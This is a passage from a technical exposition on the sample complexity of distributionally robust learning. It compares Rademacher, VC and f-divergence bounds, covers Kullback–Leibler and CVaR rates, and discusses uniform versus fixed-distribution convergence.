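The covering argument requires a finite list of models whose losses approximate those of the class on every possible case. Some very simple classes have no such list. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the example of classifiers that label a number 1 if it lies in some interval and 0 otherwise. Any two different intervals give some number different labels, so their zero-one losses on that number differ by 1. No finite list can come within 0.4 of every interval's loss, so Duchi and Namkoong's bound gives no information. Yet the class has a VC dimension of only 2, and ERM learns it easily.

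Zhou and Liu replace the covering number with Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one gives each sampled case a random plus or minus sign and finds the largest signed average loss of any model in the class. The average of this maximum, over random signs and samples, measures how well the class can fit noise. It depends only on losses at the sampled cases, so a disagreement between two intervals at an unsampled number has no effect.

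Let R be the Rademacher complexity of the functions (loss − η)_+^(k*), taken over all models and all relevant thresholds. Zhou and Liu prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess worst-case risk is at most

2c_k(ρ) R^(1/k*) + 3M (c_k(ρ)²/(c_k(ρ) − 1)) (log(2/δ)/(2n))^(1/(2k*)).

For typical classes, R is of order n^(-1/2), so both terms are of order n^(-1/(2k*)). At k = 2 this is n^(-1/4), compared with Duchi and Namkoong's n^(-1/2), so halving the guaranteed error would take 16 times as much data instead of 4. At k = 3/2 it is n^(-1/6), compared with their n^(-1/3), so halving the guaranteed error would take 64 times as much data instead of 8.

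The slower rate comes from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. Consider a loss of 0 or 1 with k* = 3, a threshold of 0 and a million cases. The average cubed loss is then the probability p of the loss, and its standard error is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 0.0005. The cube root of 0.0005 is about 0.08, which is roughly the error the bound allows. But the cube root is not steep at p = 1/2, so an error of 0.0005 there changes it by less than 0.0003. The cube root is steep only near zero, where the sampling error is so small that the resulting error is only about 0.01, as in the previous section. The true error therefore never gets near 0.08. Aigner-Horev and colleagues also attribute the slower rate to Zhou and Liu's analysis not accounting for how the sampling error and the steepness vary together with p.

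Showing that distributionally robust learning is slower requires a lower bound, not just a slower upper bound. The known lower bounds decrease as n^(-1/max(k*, 2)).

The wider coverage is also more limited than it first appears. To turn R into a number, Zhou and Liu bound it with an integral over sup-norm covering numbers. That integral is infinite for the interval class, so such a class needs another bound on R, for instance through its VC dimension. Their theorem also assumes a bounded space of cases and upper semicontinuous losses (a mild continuity condition), and Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that an arbitrary VC class need not satisfy these assumptions.

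Duchi and Namkoong work through the examples of linear classifiers with hinge loss, regression with functions from a Gaussian kernel space, and neural networks with one hidden layer. All three have finite covering numbers that grow slowly enough for their argument to give the faster rate in n, up to logarithmic factors.

### A simulation with linear classifiers

Zhou and Liu also trained linear classifiers with hinge loss on simulated data. They drew each input from a standard normal distribution, labelled it by which side of a random hyperplane it fell on, and flipped 10% of the labels.

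With 5 input dimensions and no penalty on the weights, the worst-case test risk fell faster with the sample size when k was larger. But at small sample sizes, larger k gave higher error, which Zhou and Liu attribute to constants in their bound that increase with k. At k = 2, they compared 5, 15 and 20 dimensions, scaling the inputs to keep their typical length the same, and the gap between training and test risk grew with the dimension. In a third experiment, also at k = 2, with only 100 training points, a stronger penalty on the squared length of the weight vector reduced the gap.

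These results are consistent with the theory but cannot distinguish between the two rates. Under both, convergence gets faster as k rises towards 2. Above 2, n^(-1/(2k*)) keeps improving while n^(-1/max(k*, 2)) stays at n^(-1/2), but Zhou and Liu describe the trend without fitting an exponent. Their data also come from one fixed distribution, not from the hardest one for each n. The inputs are normal and therefore unbounded, which violates the assumptions of both theorems.

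### The matching bound for classification

For zero-one loss, Aigner-Horev and colleagues closed the gap in August 2026 without using the dual formula. A classifier's worst-case risk depends only on its ordinary error rate p, through the function q(p) from the previous section, so it is enough to know how precisely p can be estimated from the sample and how much q amplifies the estimation error.

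Classical VC theory answers the question about precision. With high probability, every classifier in the class has a sample error rate that differs from its true rate p by at most about

√(p·d/n) + d/n,

up to logarithms. For a single classifier the corresponding error is √(p/n) + 1/n. A class of VC dimension d on n cases thus behaves like a single classifier on n/d cases. The earlier comparison of amplification with sampling error therefore carries over, with d/n in place of 1/n. For a fixed radius, the largest error in the worst-case risk is of order ρ^(1/k)(d/n)^(1/k*) when k is below 2 and √(d/n) when k is 2 or more.

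The resulting sample complexity, for a failure probability of δ, is

max{1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^max(k*, 2)} · (d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for every class with VC dimension d and at least three classifiers, and it applies even to learners that may output a classifier from outside the class.

At k = 2, this shows that an earlier lower bound had the right exponent of ε. Aigner-Horev and colleagues recall that in 2023 Zhou and Liu had a lower bound of order d/ε² for the chi-square set, but an upper bound of order d/ε⁴.

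When the radius ρ is small, the robust term affects the rate only at small ε. At k = 3/2 this term is ρ²/ε³, which exceeds the ordinary 1/ε² only when ε is below ρ². With ρ = 0.1, learning to within an excess of 0.05 or 0.02 takes about the same order of data as average-loss learning, and the slower rate begins at about 0.01. The slow asymptotic rate may therefore not matter at the accuracy a practitioner wants.

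### Robust learning when a perfect classifier exists

Robust learning loses much of the advantage that average-loss learning gains when some classifier in the class makes no errors. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the sample complexity is then

max{1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k*)} · (d + log(1/δ)).

For a fixed radius, the exponent of 1/ε in the sample count rises from 1 to k* for every k, including values above 2. The count grows as 1/ε² at k = 2 and as 1/ε^(4/3) at k = 4.

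Suppose a scan program has made no errors on its training sample, and the sample is large enough to guarantee an ordinary error rate of at most 1 in 10,000. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the worst-case risk may still be 1%. Reducing that risk tenfold, to 0.1%, requires an ordinary error rate of about 1 in a million, which takes about 100 times as much data. Reducing the ordinary error rate tenfold takes about 10 times as much.

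When k is below 2, problems with a perfect classifier are as hard as problems without one, up to logarithmic factors. Even when a perfect classifier exists, no learner can guarantee an ordinary error rate below the order of d/n, and reweighting raises this rate to ρ^(1/k)(d/n)^(1/k*). This lower bound also holds in the general case, because a learner that must succeed on all distributions must succeed on those with a perfect classifier.

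### Dimension, logarithms and unbounded losses

The bounds differ in how the number of samples grows with the complexity of the class. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and treats the radius as fixed.

| Upper bound | Class of models | Samples at k = 2 | Samples at k = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Namkoong | Lipschitz losses, d parameters | d/ε² | d^(3/2)/ε³ |
| Zhou and Liu | Linear classifiers with hinge loss, d dimensions | d/ε⁴ | d/ε⁶ |
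| Aigner-Horev and colleagues | Zero-one loss, VC dimension d | d/ε² | d/ε³ |

At k = 3/2, Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound on the data needed to reach a given error is 1,000 times larger for a model with d = 100 parameters than for a model with one. This d^(3/2) growth comes from their proof, in which the covering argument contributes a factor of √d to the error. The error shrinks as n^(-1/3), so solving for n cubes that factor. At k = 5/4 the same calculation gives d^(5/2), or 100,000 times as much data. Their lower bound covers only a single parameter, so it does not depend on d, and they list the correct dependence as an open problem.

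The result for zero-one loss suggests that the true dependence on d may be only linear. It doesn't prove this for other losses, because it relies on the worst-case risk depending only on the error rate. For a Lipschitz loss, two models with the same average loss can have very different worst-case risks.

Logarithmic factors also remain. Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound contains a logarithm of n that their lower bound lacks, and so does the bound of Aigner-Horev and colleagues in the general case. When a perfect classifier exists, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that a learner that takes a majority vote of several classifiers needs no logarithm, but that for some classes any learner that must output a member of the class does. A logarithmic factor is small next to a change of exponent. As the target ε falls from 0.1 to 0.001, log(1/ε) triples, while 1/ε³ grows a millionfold.

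The omission of unbounded losses is more serious, since squared error, for example, has no upper limit when the data have none. The dual formula requires the k*-th moment of the loss to be finite. Suppose the probability of a loss above s falls off as s^(-4). The mean and variance of the loss are then finite, and ERM faces no special difficulty. At k = 3/2 the worst-case risk is also finite, because it requires only a third moment. At k = 5/4 it requires a fifth moment, so it is infinite for every model with such losses. Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample theorem does not cover unbounded losses, and they leave even those with exponentially decaying tails to future work.

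## How does the cost depend on the divergence chosen?

The Cressie–Read results for k above 1 do not cover several common divergences, including Kullback–Leibler and total variation. Li covers all f-divergences and shows that the growth of f(t)/t for large t determines how many samples are needed to estimate the worst-case risk of a single fixed model whose loss lies between −B and B. Depending on f, the number of samples can grow as 1/ε², as a higher power of 1/ε or exponentially in 1/ε, and for some divergences no finite number is enough for every data distribution. Li writes φ for f and τ for the radius ρ.

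### The growth function

Suppose a distribution Q makes some set of cases t times as common as P does, so that the set has probability q under Q and q/t under P. The set then contributes (q/t)·f(t) to the divergence, which is f(t)/t for each unit of probability under Q. Li calls this ratio the growth function:

g(t) = f(t)/t for t ≥ 1.

Convexity of f ensures that g never decreases. Its inverse, g^(-1)(y), is the smallest t of at least 1 at which g reaches y.

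The set's contribution q·g(t) cannot exceed the radius ρ, so Q can make these cases at most g^(-1)(ρ/q) times as common. The rarest loss that reweighting can raise to probability q therefore has a probability of about

q / g^(-1)(ρ/q)

under P. For the chi-square divergence, g(t) is close to t/2 when t is large, and the largest multiplier is about 2ρ/q. For Kullback–Leibler, g(t) is close to log t − 1, and the largest multiplier is about exp(ρ/q + 1).

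### The lower bound

This calculation also gives a lower bound on the sample size. Suppose the loss is B with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is just large enough for reweighting to raise the probability of a loss of B to ε/B. The worst-case risk is then ε, but it would be 0 if the loss were always 0. By Le Cam's argument, no method can reliably distinguish these two possibilities from fewer than about 1/(2p) cases, and 1/p is about g^(-1)(ρB/ε)·B/ε.

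Li obtains a second term from a common loss. Mixing a small share s of certain loss into both P and Q does not increase the divergence between them, so the worst-case probability q rises by at least s(1 − q). Detecting a change of size s in the frequency of a common loss takes on the order of 1/s² cases. Together, the two arguments show that every estimator needs at least the order of

B²/ε² + g^(-1)(ρB/ε)·B/ε

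samples. For the Cressie–Read family with k above 1, g^(-1)(y) grows as y^(1/(k−1)). The second term is then of order (B/ε)^(k/(k−1)), which agrees with the lower bound of Duchi and Namkoong.

### Why a cap on the density ratio gives the upper bound

The upper bound applies to the ordinary plug-in estimate, but the proof compares that estimate with one in which no density ratio may exceed a cap C. The capped estimate is easier to analyse because a single observation has limited influence on it. The proof has to show that the cap changes the worst-case risk very little.

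Take any density ratio r in the uncertainty set and cut it down to C wherever it is larger. The average of r is then below 1, so raise its smallest values until the average is 1 again. Both steps move the ratio closer to 1, so the divergence does not increase. If the loss lies between 0 and B (adding a constant to the loss ensures this), the expected loss falls by at most B times the probability that Q gives to cases with r above C. Each unit of that probability contributes at least g(C) to the divergence, so there can be at most ρ/g(C) of it. The cap therefore lowers the worst-case risk by at most

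Bρ/g(C).

Li chooses C = g^(-1)(4Bρ/ε), which keeps this bias below ε/4. For a radius ρ = 0.1 and a target error ε = B/100, the cap C is about 82 for chi-square, 990 for k = 3/2 and 6 × 10^17 for Kullback–Leibler.

The remaining task is to bound the sampling error of the capped problem. Its dual formula has two variables, λ for the constraint on the divergence and μ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. For fixed λ and μ, the capped risk is an ordinary average of one term per case. Li shows that restricting λ to between ε/(4ρ) and 2B/ρ, and μ to between −B and B, adds at most another ε/4 of error. Within these limits each term is at most (3 + 2C)B, and small changes in λ and μ have a bounded effect, so it is enough to control the error on a fine grid of their values.

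Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the terms, would now give a sample size of order B²C²/ε². That is 1/ε⁴ for chi-square and 1/ε⁶ for k = 3/2, the same exponents as in Zhou and Liu's bound. Bernstein's inequality does better because it also uses the average squared size V of the terms. With n cases the error is at most about

√(V/n) + BC/n,

up to logarithms. At the best λ and μ, the term for a case is at most 3B + 2B·r, where r is the case's density ratio under some distribution in the uncertainty set. V is therefore of order B² times 1 + E_P[r²]. Since r² equals f(r) multiplied by r/g(r), and f(r) averages at most ρ, the large ratios add at most ρ times the largest value of t/g(t) for t up to C.

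The change at k = 2 follows from this last quantity. For chi-square, t/g(t) approaches 2 as t grows, so V stays of order B² however high the cap is, and B²/ε² samples are enough up to logarithmic factors. For k below 2, t/g(t) keeps growing, and V reaches order BCε at the cap. Dividing by ε² gives a sample size of order BC/ε, which has the same form as the second term of the lower bound.

### Results for common divergences

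The table lists Li's results, without logarithmic factors and with the radius fixed. The third column shows how g(t) behaves for large t.

| Divergence | f(t) | g(t) for large t | Samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 0 up to 1/α, infinite beyond | infinite | B²/(αε²) |
| Cressie–Read, k > 1 | (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)) | grows as t^(k−1) | (B/ε)^max(2, k/(k−1)) |
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | grows as log t | exponential in ρB/ε |
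| Jeffreys | (t − 1) log t | grows as log t | exponential in ρB/ε |
| Total variation | abs(t − 1)/2 | approaches 1/2 | no number serves all P |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | approaches 1 | no number serves all P |
| Burg entropy | −log t + t − 1 | approaches 1 | no number serves all P |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | approaches 1 | no number serves all P |
| Cressie–Read, k < 1 | same formula as for k > 1 | approaches 1/(1 − k) | no number serves all P |

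Three of these divergences belong to the last row. Up to constant factors, Hellinger is the Cressie–Read divergence with k = 1/2, Neyman chi-square has k = −1, and Burg entropy is the limit at k = 0. Burg entropy is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence with P and Q exchanged, and the Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two. Jeffreys therefore grows at least as fast as Kullback–Leibler, so it has a finite sample size although Burg entropy has none.

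### Kullback–Leibler

For a loss that has probability p under P and q under Q, the Kullback–Leibler constraint is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

When q and p are both small, with p far below q, the second term is about −q. The largest possible q then satisfies q log(q/p) − q ≈ ρ, which gives

p ≈ q exp(−ρ/q − 1).

With a radius of 0.1 and q = 0.01, the exponential is e^(-11) and p is about 1.7 × 10^(-7), so a loss that occurs about once in 6 million samples has a worst-case probability of 0.01. With q = 0.005, the exponential is e^(-21), and the loss occurs about once in 260 billion samples, which makes it about 44,000 times as rare.

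The next table gives the same calculation for other divergences, solved exactly at a radius of 0.1. Each entry is the number of samples in which the loss occurs once on average.

| Worst-case probability | Kullback–Leibler | k = 3/2 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 45 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 6 million | 8,100 | 2,200 |
| 0.005 | 260 billion | 54,000 | 8,400 |

At a worst-case probability of 0.1, the choice of divergence hardly matters. The Kullback–Leibler numbers become extreme only when the worst-case probability is small compared with the radius, because the exponent is the ratio of the radius to that probability. For a worst-case probability of 0.01, the loss occurs once in about 630 samples at a radius of 0.01, and once in about 7 × 10^45 at a radius of 1.

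The two-point argument converts these frequencies into sample sizes. With a radius of 0.1 and fewer than 3 million cases, every estimator has at least a 1/4 chance of being off by 0.005 or more under some distribution of losses between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.0025 with probability above 3/4, an estimator needs more than 130 billion cases.

The same effect makes the rate logarithmic in the sample size. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the worst-case probability of a loss with probability p behaves as ρ/log(1/p) as p goes to zero. A sample of n can easily miss a loss that occurs once in n cases, and the worst-case probability of such a loss is 0.012 when n is a million, 0.0068 when n is a billion and 0.0047 when n is a trillion. At k = 3/2, each of these thousandfold increases in data would cut the worst-case probability by a factor of about 10.

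Li's upper and lower bounds together show that the sample size is exponential in ρB/ε, but they don't determine the constant multiplying ρB/ε in the exponent, which is 1/2 in the general lower bound and 4 in the upper bound. When ρB/ε is 10, the exponential factors are e^5, or about 150, and e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Part of this gap arises because the lower bound is general. Its proof sets aside half of the radius for the cases without the loss, but under Kullback–Leibler those cases use almost none of it. In the example with q = 0.01, Li's formula therefore rules out only samples of up to about 20,000 cases, while the direct calculation rules out samples of up to 3 million.

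The dual formula gives another view of the difficulty. Minimising Li's version of it over μ leaves

worst-case risk = inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(loss/λ)] }.

This risk depends on the exponential of the loss, whereas the Cressie–Read risk depends on a power of the loss. In the example with q = 0.01, the best λ is about 0.09, so a case with loss 1 has about 60,000 times the weight of a case with loss 0.

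Much smaller bounds for Kullback–Leibler exist, but they depend on the data distribution. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sample size that grows only as 1/ε² times the inverse of the smallest positive probability in the problem. If every possible event has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the losses that occur once in 6 million samples cannot exist. The exponential count applies when nobody knows such a minimum.

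### CVaR and the factor 1/α

CVaR caps the density ratio at 1/α, so the number of cases needed has the same exponent of ε as for an average and grows only by a constant factor that depends on α. Suppose α is 0.01 and the loss is 1 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. CVaR is then 0.005/0.01, or 0.5. The observed frequency of the loss in n cases has a variance of about 0.005/n, and dividing the frequency by 0.01 multiplies the variance by 10,000, to about 50/n. An estimate of an average loss of 0.5 from losses of 0 and 1 has a variance of only 0.25/n, so CVaR needs about 200 times as many cases here, whatever the target accuracy.

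Li's general lower bound contains 1/α only in the smaller term B/(αε). To match the upper bound of B²/(αε²), Li uses two loss probabilities that are close to each other and of order α. Probabilities of this size give the largest sampling noise before the worst-case risk reaches B.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues had already found the 1/α factor in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020). They bounded how far the plug-in worst-case risk of a small random batch of n cases falls below the true value on average. The shortfall is at most of order B/√(αn) for CVaR and B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) for chi-square. They derived the chi-square bound by writing the chi-square risk as a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels α. For losses that take only two values, neither bound can be improved by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

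The shortfall can be much smaller when the loss distribution has no large gaps. Levy and colleagues show that the shortfall falls as 1/n for every f-divergence set, whatever its size, if the quantiles of the loss change at a bounded rate. A rare large loss with nothing between it and the ordinary losses violates this condition. In their experiments with linear classifiers on images of digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error from the shortfall was negligible even with batches of 10.

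For learning with convex losses that change at a bounded rate with the parameters, they also give a method that minimises CVaR to within ε using on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors and regardless of the number of parameters. Each evaluation uses one randomly drawn case, so the same bound applies to the number of samples. They prove a matching lower bound, which holds even if each draw reveals the loss of every possible model on that case. For chi-square with a fixed radius, their method needs on the order of ρ/ε³ evaluations, while a known lower bound is on the order of ρ/ε². Duchi and Namkoong's analysis of the plug-in learner gives 1/ε², but with a factor that depends on the number of parameters.

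### Divergences that allow any rare loss to become common

When g(t) approaches a finite limit, a unit of probability contributes a bounded amount of divergence, however rare the cases it is placed on are under P. A fixed radius then allows a fixed amount of probability to move onto any loss with positive probability. For total variation, reweighting can raise the probability of a loss from p to p + ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a loss that occurs once in a trillion cases has a worst-case probability of 0.1, and so does a loss a million times rarer. At the same radius, the worst-case probability of a very rare loss approaches 0.098 for Hellinger, 0.095 for Burg entropy and 0.091 for Neyman chi-square.

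But if the loss is impossible under P, its worst-case probability is 0. The worst-case risk therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.1·B as soon as p becomes positive. By the two-point argument, for any estimator that uses at most 1/(2p) cases, either this p or p = 0 gives at least a 1/4 probability of an error of at least half this jump. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no sample size is enough for every distribution. A finite sample is enough for any one distribution, and Li gives a bound that depends on how large the density ratios of a nearly worst-case Q are.

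### Absolute continuity

The jump at p = 0 comes from absolute continuity, the requirement that Q only reweight cases that can occur under P. This rules out scans from a scanner the hospital never uses, but allows Q to include many scans from one the hospital uses for one patient in a trillion.

Dropping this requirement makes total variation easy to estimate. Q may then move a probability of up to ρ to any outcome, whether or not it occurs under P. A loss with p = 0 now has a worst-case probability of ρ, only a trillionth below that of a loss with p equal to one in a trillion. For losses between 0 and B, the worst Q takes a probability of ρ away from the cases with the lowest losses and moves it to an outcome with loss B. This gives

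worst-case risk = ρB + (1 − ρ)·CVaR at level 1 − ρ.

Only the CVaR term requires data. At ρ = 0.1, this term is the average loss over the worst 90% of cases, which is about as easy to estimate as an ordinary average. The required sample size is of order B²/ε² for every P.

Estimation becomes easier because the quantity to estimate has changed. The learner has to know the largest possible loss, B, in advance, and the worst-case risk includes ρB even if that loss never occurs. With zero-one loss, the worst-case risk is the error rate plus ρ, capped at 1, so it ranks classifiers as their average risk does. This uncertainty set is the wrong choice for someone who wants protection only against changes in the frequency of real cases.

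Li notes that the same approach works for other divergences with a bounded g, such as Hellinger, under a generalised definition of f-divergence. For each unit of probability that Q places on outcomes impossible under P, this definition adds the limit of f(t)/t as t → ∞ to the divergence. The limit is infinite for chi-square and Kullback–Leibler, so Q still cannot place probability on such outcomes and the sample sizes in the table do not change.

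### From estimating a risk to learning a model

Li's theorems concern estimating a value, and Li leaves open the extension to choosing among models. Parts of it follow from arguments already made. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so, as in the earlier covering argument, estimating all N models accurately adds only a log N term to the sample size.

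The Kullback–Leibler lower bound also applies to learning. The bound in the earlier staking problem depends on the divergence only through how far reweighting can raise the probability of a loss that occurs with probability 1/n. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1 and a million cases, reweighting can raise that probability to 0.012. The same calculation then shows that every learner has an excess worst-case risk of at least 0.003 times the largest stake, with probability at least 0.18 under one of two distributions. With a billion cases, this bound on the excess falls only to 0.0017 times the largest stake. No learner can therefore avoid the logarithmic rate over all bounded problems.

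The upper bounds are less complete for rich classes of models. Aigner-Horev and colleagues settle classification with zero-one loss for every k above 1, but their constants depend on k. They leave the Kullback–Leibler case open and suggest that the sample size it requires may not be polynomial in 1/ε.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, extend the growth function to decisions made over T stages, where the uncertainty set applies to the total cost. Finding a nearly optimal policy takes at most the order of

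T³ g^(-1)(16Tρ/ε)²/ε²

samples for each combination of state and action at each stage, up to logarithms. For Kullback–Leibler this is exponential in Tρ/ε. The growth function enters squared, as it would in the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, so at k = 2 the sample size grows as 1/ε⁴. For a single fixed model, where T plays no role, Li's sharper argument gives 1/ε².

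## Does the slow rate appear for a fixed data distribution?

The lower bounds use a hard distribution whose large loss becomes rarer as the sample size n grows. A hospital's patients do not change in this way as the hospital collects more scans. For a fixed distribution with bounded losses, the error in a model's worst-case risk falls as n^(-1/2), even for k below 2. Heavy-tailed losses and problems with a perfect classifier are exceptions.

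### Uniform and pointwise rates

A learning curve plots a learner's expected error on one distribution against the sample size. A uniform rate bounds the curves of all distributions in a class with the same constant, whereas a pointwise rate allows each distribution its own constant. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) that a uniform bound captures only the upper envelope of the curves. A different curve can be the highest at each sample size, so the envelope can fall more slowly than any single curve.

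Suppose a learner chooses between a perfect classifier and one that errs on a fraction p of cases, and picks the faulty one whenever a sample of n cases shows no difference. Its expected error is p(1 − p)^n. For any fixed p, this falls exponentially as n grows, and at p = 0.01 and n = 1,000 it is 0.0000004. But the p that gives the largest error changes with n. It is 1/(n + 1), where the error is about 0.37/n. The uniform rate, which takes the worst p at each n, is therefore 1/n.

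The gap also occurs outside classification. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) reports that each of the hard distributions used to prove earlier uniform lower bounds for that problem allows exponentially fast learning.

### A rare loss with a fixed probability

The two-valued loss shows what changes when p stays fixed. With a loss of 1, the worst-case risk is q(p). Once n is large, the plug-in estimate's error is, as before, about the slope q′(p) times the sampling error √(p/n) in the frequency of the loss. With the constants included, the standard error of the worst-case risk is about

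(1/k*) (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) p^(1/2 − 1/k) n^(−1/2).

With p fixed, only the last factor depends on n. Robustness therefore costs a constant factor, and the rate stays at n^(-1/2).

For k = 3/2, the factor p^(1/2 − 1/k) is about 2 at p = 0.01 and 10 at p = 0.000001. With ρ = 1, the standard errors calculated from the exact slope of q are 0.91/√n and 2.8/√n respectively. An average of losses between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. Matching that bound takes about 3 times as many cases at p = 0.01 and about 32 times as many at p = 0.000001.

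Against the average risk of the same model, the worst-case estimate compares less favourably in standard error but has a smaller relative error. The standard error of the average risk is only √(p/n), and the worst-case standard error is 9 times as large at p = 0.01 and 2,800 times as large at p = 0.000001. But the worst-case risk is also much larger than the average risk, so its relative error is only about 40% of the average's at p = 0.01 and a third at p = 0.000001.

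Setting p = 1/n gives the slow rate n^(−1/k*) again. The next table compares the average size of the plug-in estimate's error in the two situations, for k = 3/2 and ρ = 1.

| n | Expected number of large losses at p = 0.000001 | Average error, p fixed at 0.000001 | Average error, p = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0083 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
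| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.00072 | 0.0018 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.00022 | 0.00081 |

With p fixed, the error barely changes until the sample is large enough to contain the loss, then falls quickly and settles at the n^(-1/2) rate. With p = 1/n, the error falls by a factor of only about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in data.

Kasy (2015), in *Uniformity and the delta method*, analyses this kind of failure in general. A linear approximation can be accurate at each fixed parameter value once n is large enough, even though for every n there is some value at which it is poor. One of Kasy's examples is the square root near zero, and q(p) has this shape at k = 2. If the true frequency is p and the sample frequency is 0, the error in the square root is √p, twice what the linear approximation predicts. For the cube root, at k = 3/2, the error is three times the prediction.

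For a fixed distribution, the error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate even for divergences whose uniform sample sizes are exponential or infinite. For a Kullback–Leibler set with radius 0.1, the standard error at p = 0.000001 is about 1.3/√n. For total variation, the worst-case risk is p + ρ, so once the loss has appeared in the sample, the error in the estimated risk equals the error in the observed frequency of the loss.

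### How large the sample must be

Li proves a sample-size bound for a given data distribution that holds for every f-divergence. Take a distribution Q in the uncertainty set whose expected loss is within ε/8 of the worst case, and let r be its density ratio. Then find a cap C high enough that

E_P[(r − C)_+] ≤ ε/(8B).

With high probability, the plug-in estimate with density ratios capped at C is within ε of the true worst-case risk once n is of order B²C²/ε², up to logarithms. Li states the result with the larger of C and the general cap g^(-1)(4Bρ/ε), which would remove any gain over the uniform bound, but the proof works with the distribution-dependent cap C alone.

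For the two-valued loss, r is q(p)/p on the large loss, which is about 8,300 at p = 0.000001. This cap does not grow as ε shrinks, so the sample size grows only as 1/ε². In the uniform problem, p shrinks along with ε, so the cap grows.

The bound describes the growth correctly but greatly overstates the number of cases. For ε = 0.001 it is of order 7 × 10^13, whereas the standard error of 2.8/√n reaches 0.001 at about 8 million cases. The excess arises because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which the variance argument from Li's uniform bound can replace. The average of r² is about q(p)²/p, or 70, which gives a sample size of order

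70/ε² + 8,300/ε.

The first term is larger when ε is below about 0.008, which is the worst-case risk. The sample size at that point is about 1/p, or one million. The n^(-1/2) rate therefore begins once the sample is large enough to contain several of the rare losses that dominate the worst-case risk. With ten such losses, the average error in the table is within a few per cent of the value that the standard error implies.

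### The limit theorem for a learned model

Duchi and Namkoong extend the n^(-1/2) rate from estimating one risk to learning a model's parameters θ. For a general f, they use the dual objective

g(θ, λ, η) = λ E_P[f*((loss − η)/λ)] + λρ + η,

where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. Minimising g over λ ≥ 0 and η gives the worst-case risk of the model with parameters θ. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest worst-case risk, and θ̂ those that the plug-in robust learner finds. Their theorem states that, under the conditions below,

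√n (θ̂ − θ*) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero.

The variance depends on the curvature of g and the gradients of the loss, each weighted by the worst-case density ratio. The radius is fixed here. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that the limit has no bias relative to the robust optimum, and that the same method gives limit theorems for sets based on optimal transport, such as Wasserstein sets.

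| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| f(t) grows at least as fast as t^k for some k > 1 | Kullback–Leibler, total variation and Hellinger sets |
| Finite moments of order 2k* for the loss at θ* and for its sensitivity to the parameters | Heavy-tailed losses |
| Loss differentiable in the parameters near θ* | Zero-one loss |
| A single optimum θ* | Ties, where the learner may jump between distant models |
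| g twice continuously differentiable at its optimum, with a positive-definite Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) | Kinks and flat directions, where a change of parameters hardly changes the risk |
| Some losses at θ* above the optimal threshold | A best model with constant loss, or a set so large that the worst case consists only of the largest loss |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The earlier staking problem violates them because its worst-case risk has a kink at the best stake, zero, yet the plug-in learner still finds that stake with high probability when n is large. With a gain of 0.0042 per unit and a loss of 1 per unit in one case per million, it stakes nothing when the observed frequency of the loss exceeds about one in 8 million. At n = 10 million, the chance of a lower frequency is 0.0005, and it falls exponentially as n grows. The problem is hard only when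 the frequency of the loss shrinks with n.

Under the theorem's conditions, the excess worst-case risk falls even faster than the error in the parameters. The worst-case risk is smooth and its gradient at θ* is zero, so its Taylor expansion begins with the second-order term:

excess worst-case risk ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*),

where H is the Hessian of the worst-case risk. Since θ̂ − θ* is of order n^(-1/2), the excess is of order 1/n. A hundred times as much data cuts the parameter error to a tenth and the excess risk to a hundredth.

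ERM has the same 1/n rate on average risk when its objective is smooth and has one interior optimum with a positive-definite Hessian, as *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* sets out. Under these conditions, robustness changes only the constant in front of 1/n. Estimating the chosen model's worst-case risk remains harder, because the error is still of order n^(-1/2).

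### Heavy tails and perfect classifiers

The moment condition matters in practice. Dentcheva, Penev and Ruszczyński (2015), in *Statistical Estimation of Composite Risk Functionals and Risk Optimization Problems*, prove a limit theorem for estimating the worst-case risk in the k* form of the dual, assuming bounded losses. Their simulation used unbounded losses, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 3, with k* = 2 and a multiplier c_k(ρ) of 20. The limiting standard error was 16.0/√n, against 1.73/√n for an ordinary average, so estimating the worst-case risk to the same precision takes about 86 times as many cases.

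The normal approximation was good for these data, apart from a small downward bias that shrank as n grew, but it needed larger samples when k* was higher. For heavier-tailed t-distributions, it was relatively poor at 4,000 cases with 6 and 8 degrees of freedom, and it failed with 4, where the required fourth moment is infinite.

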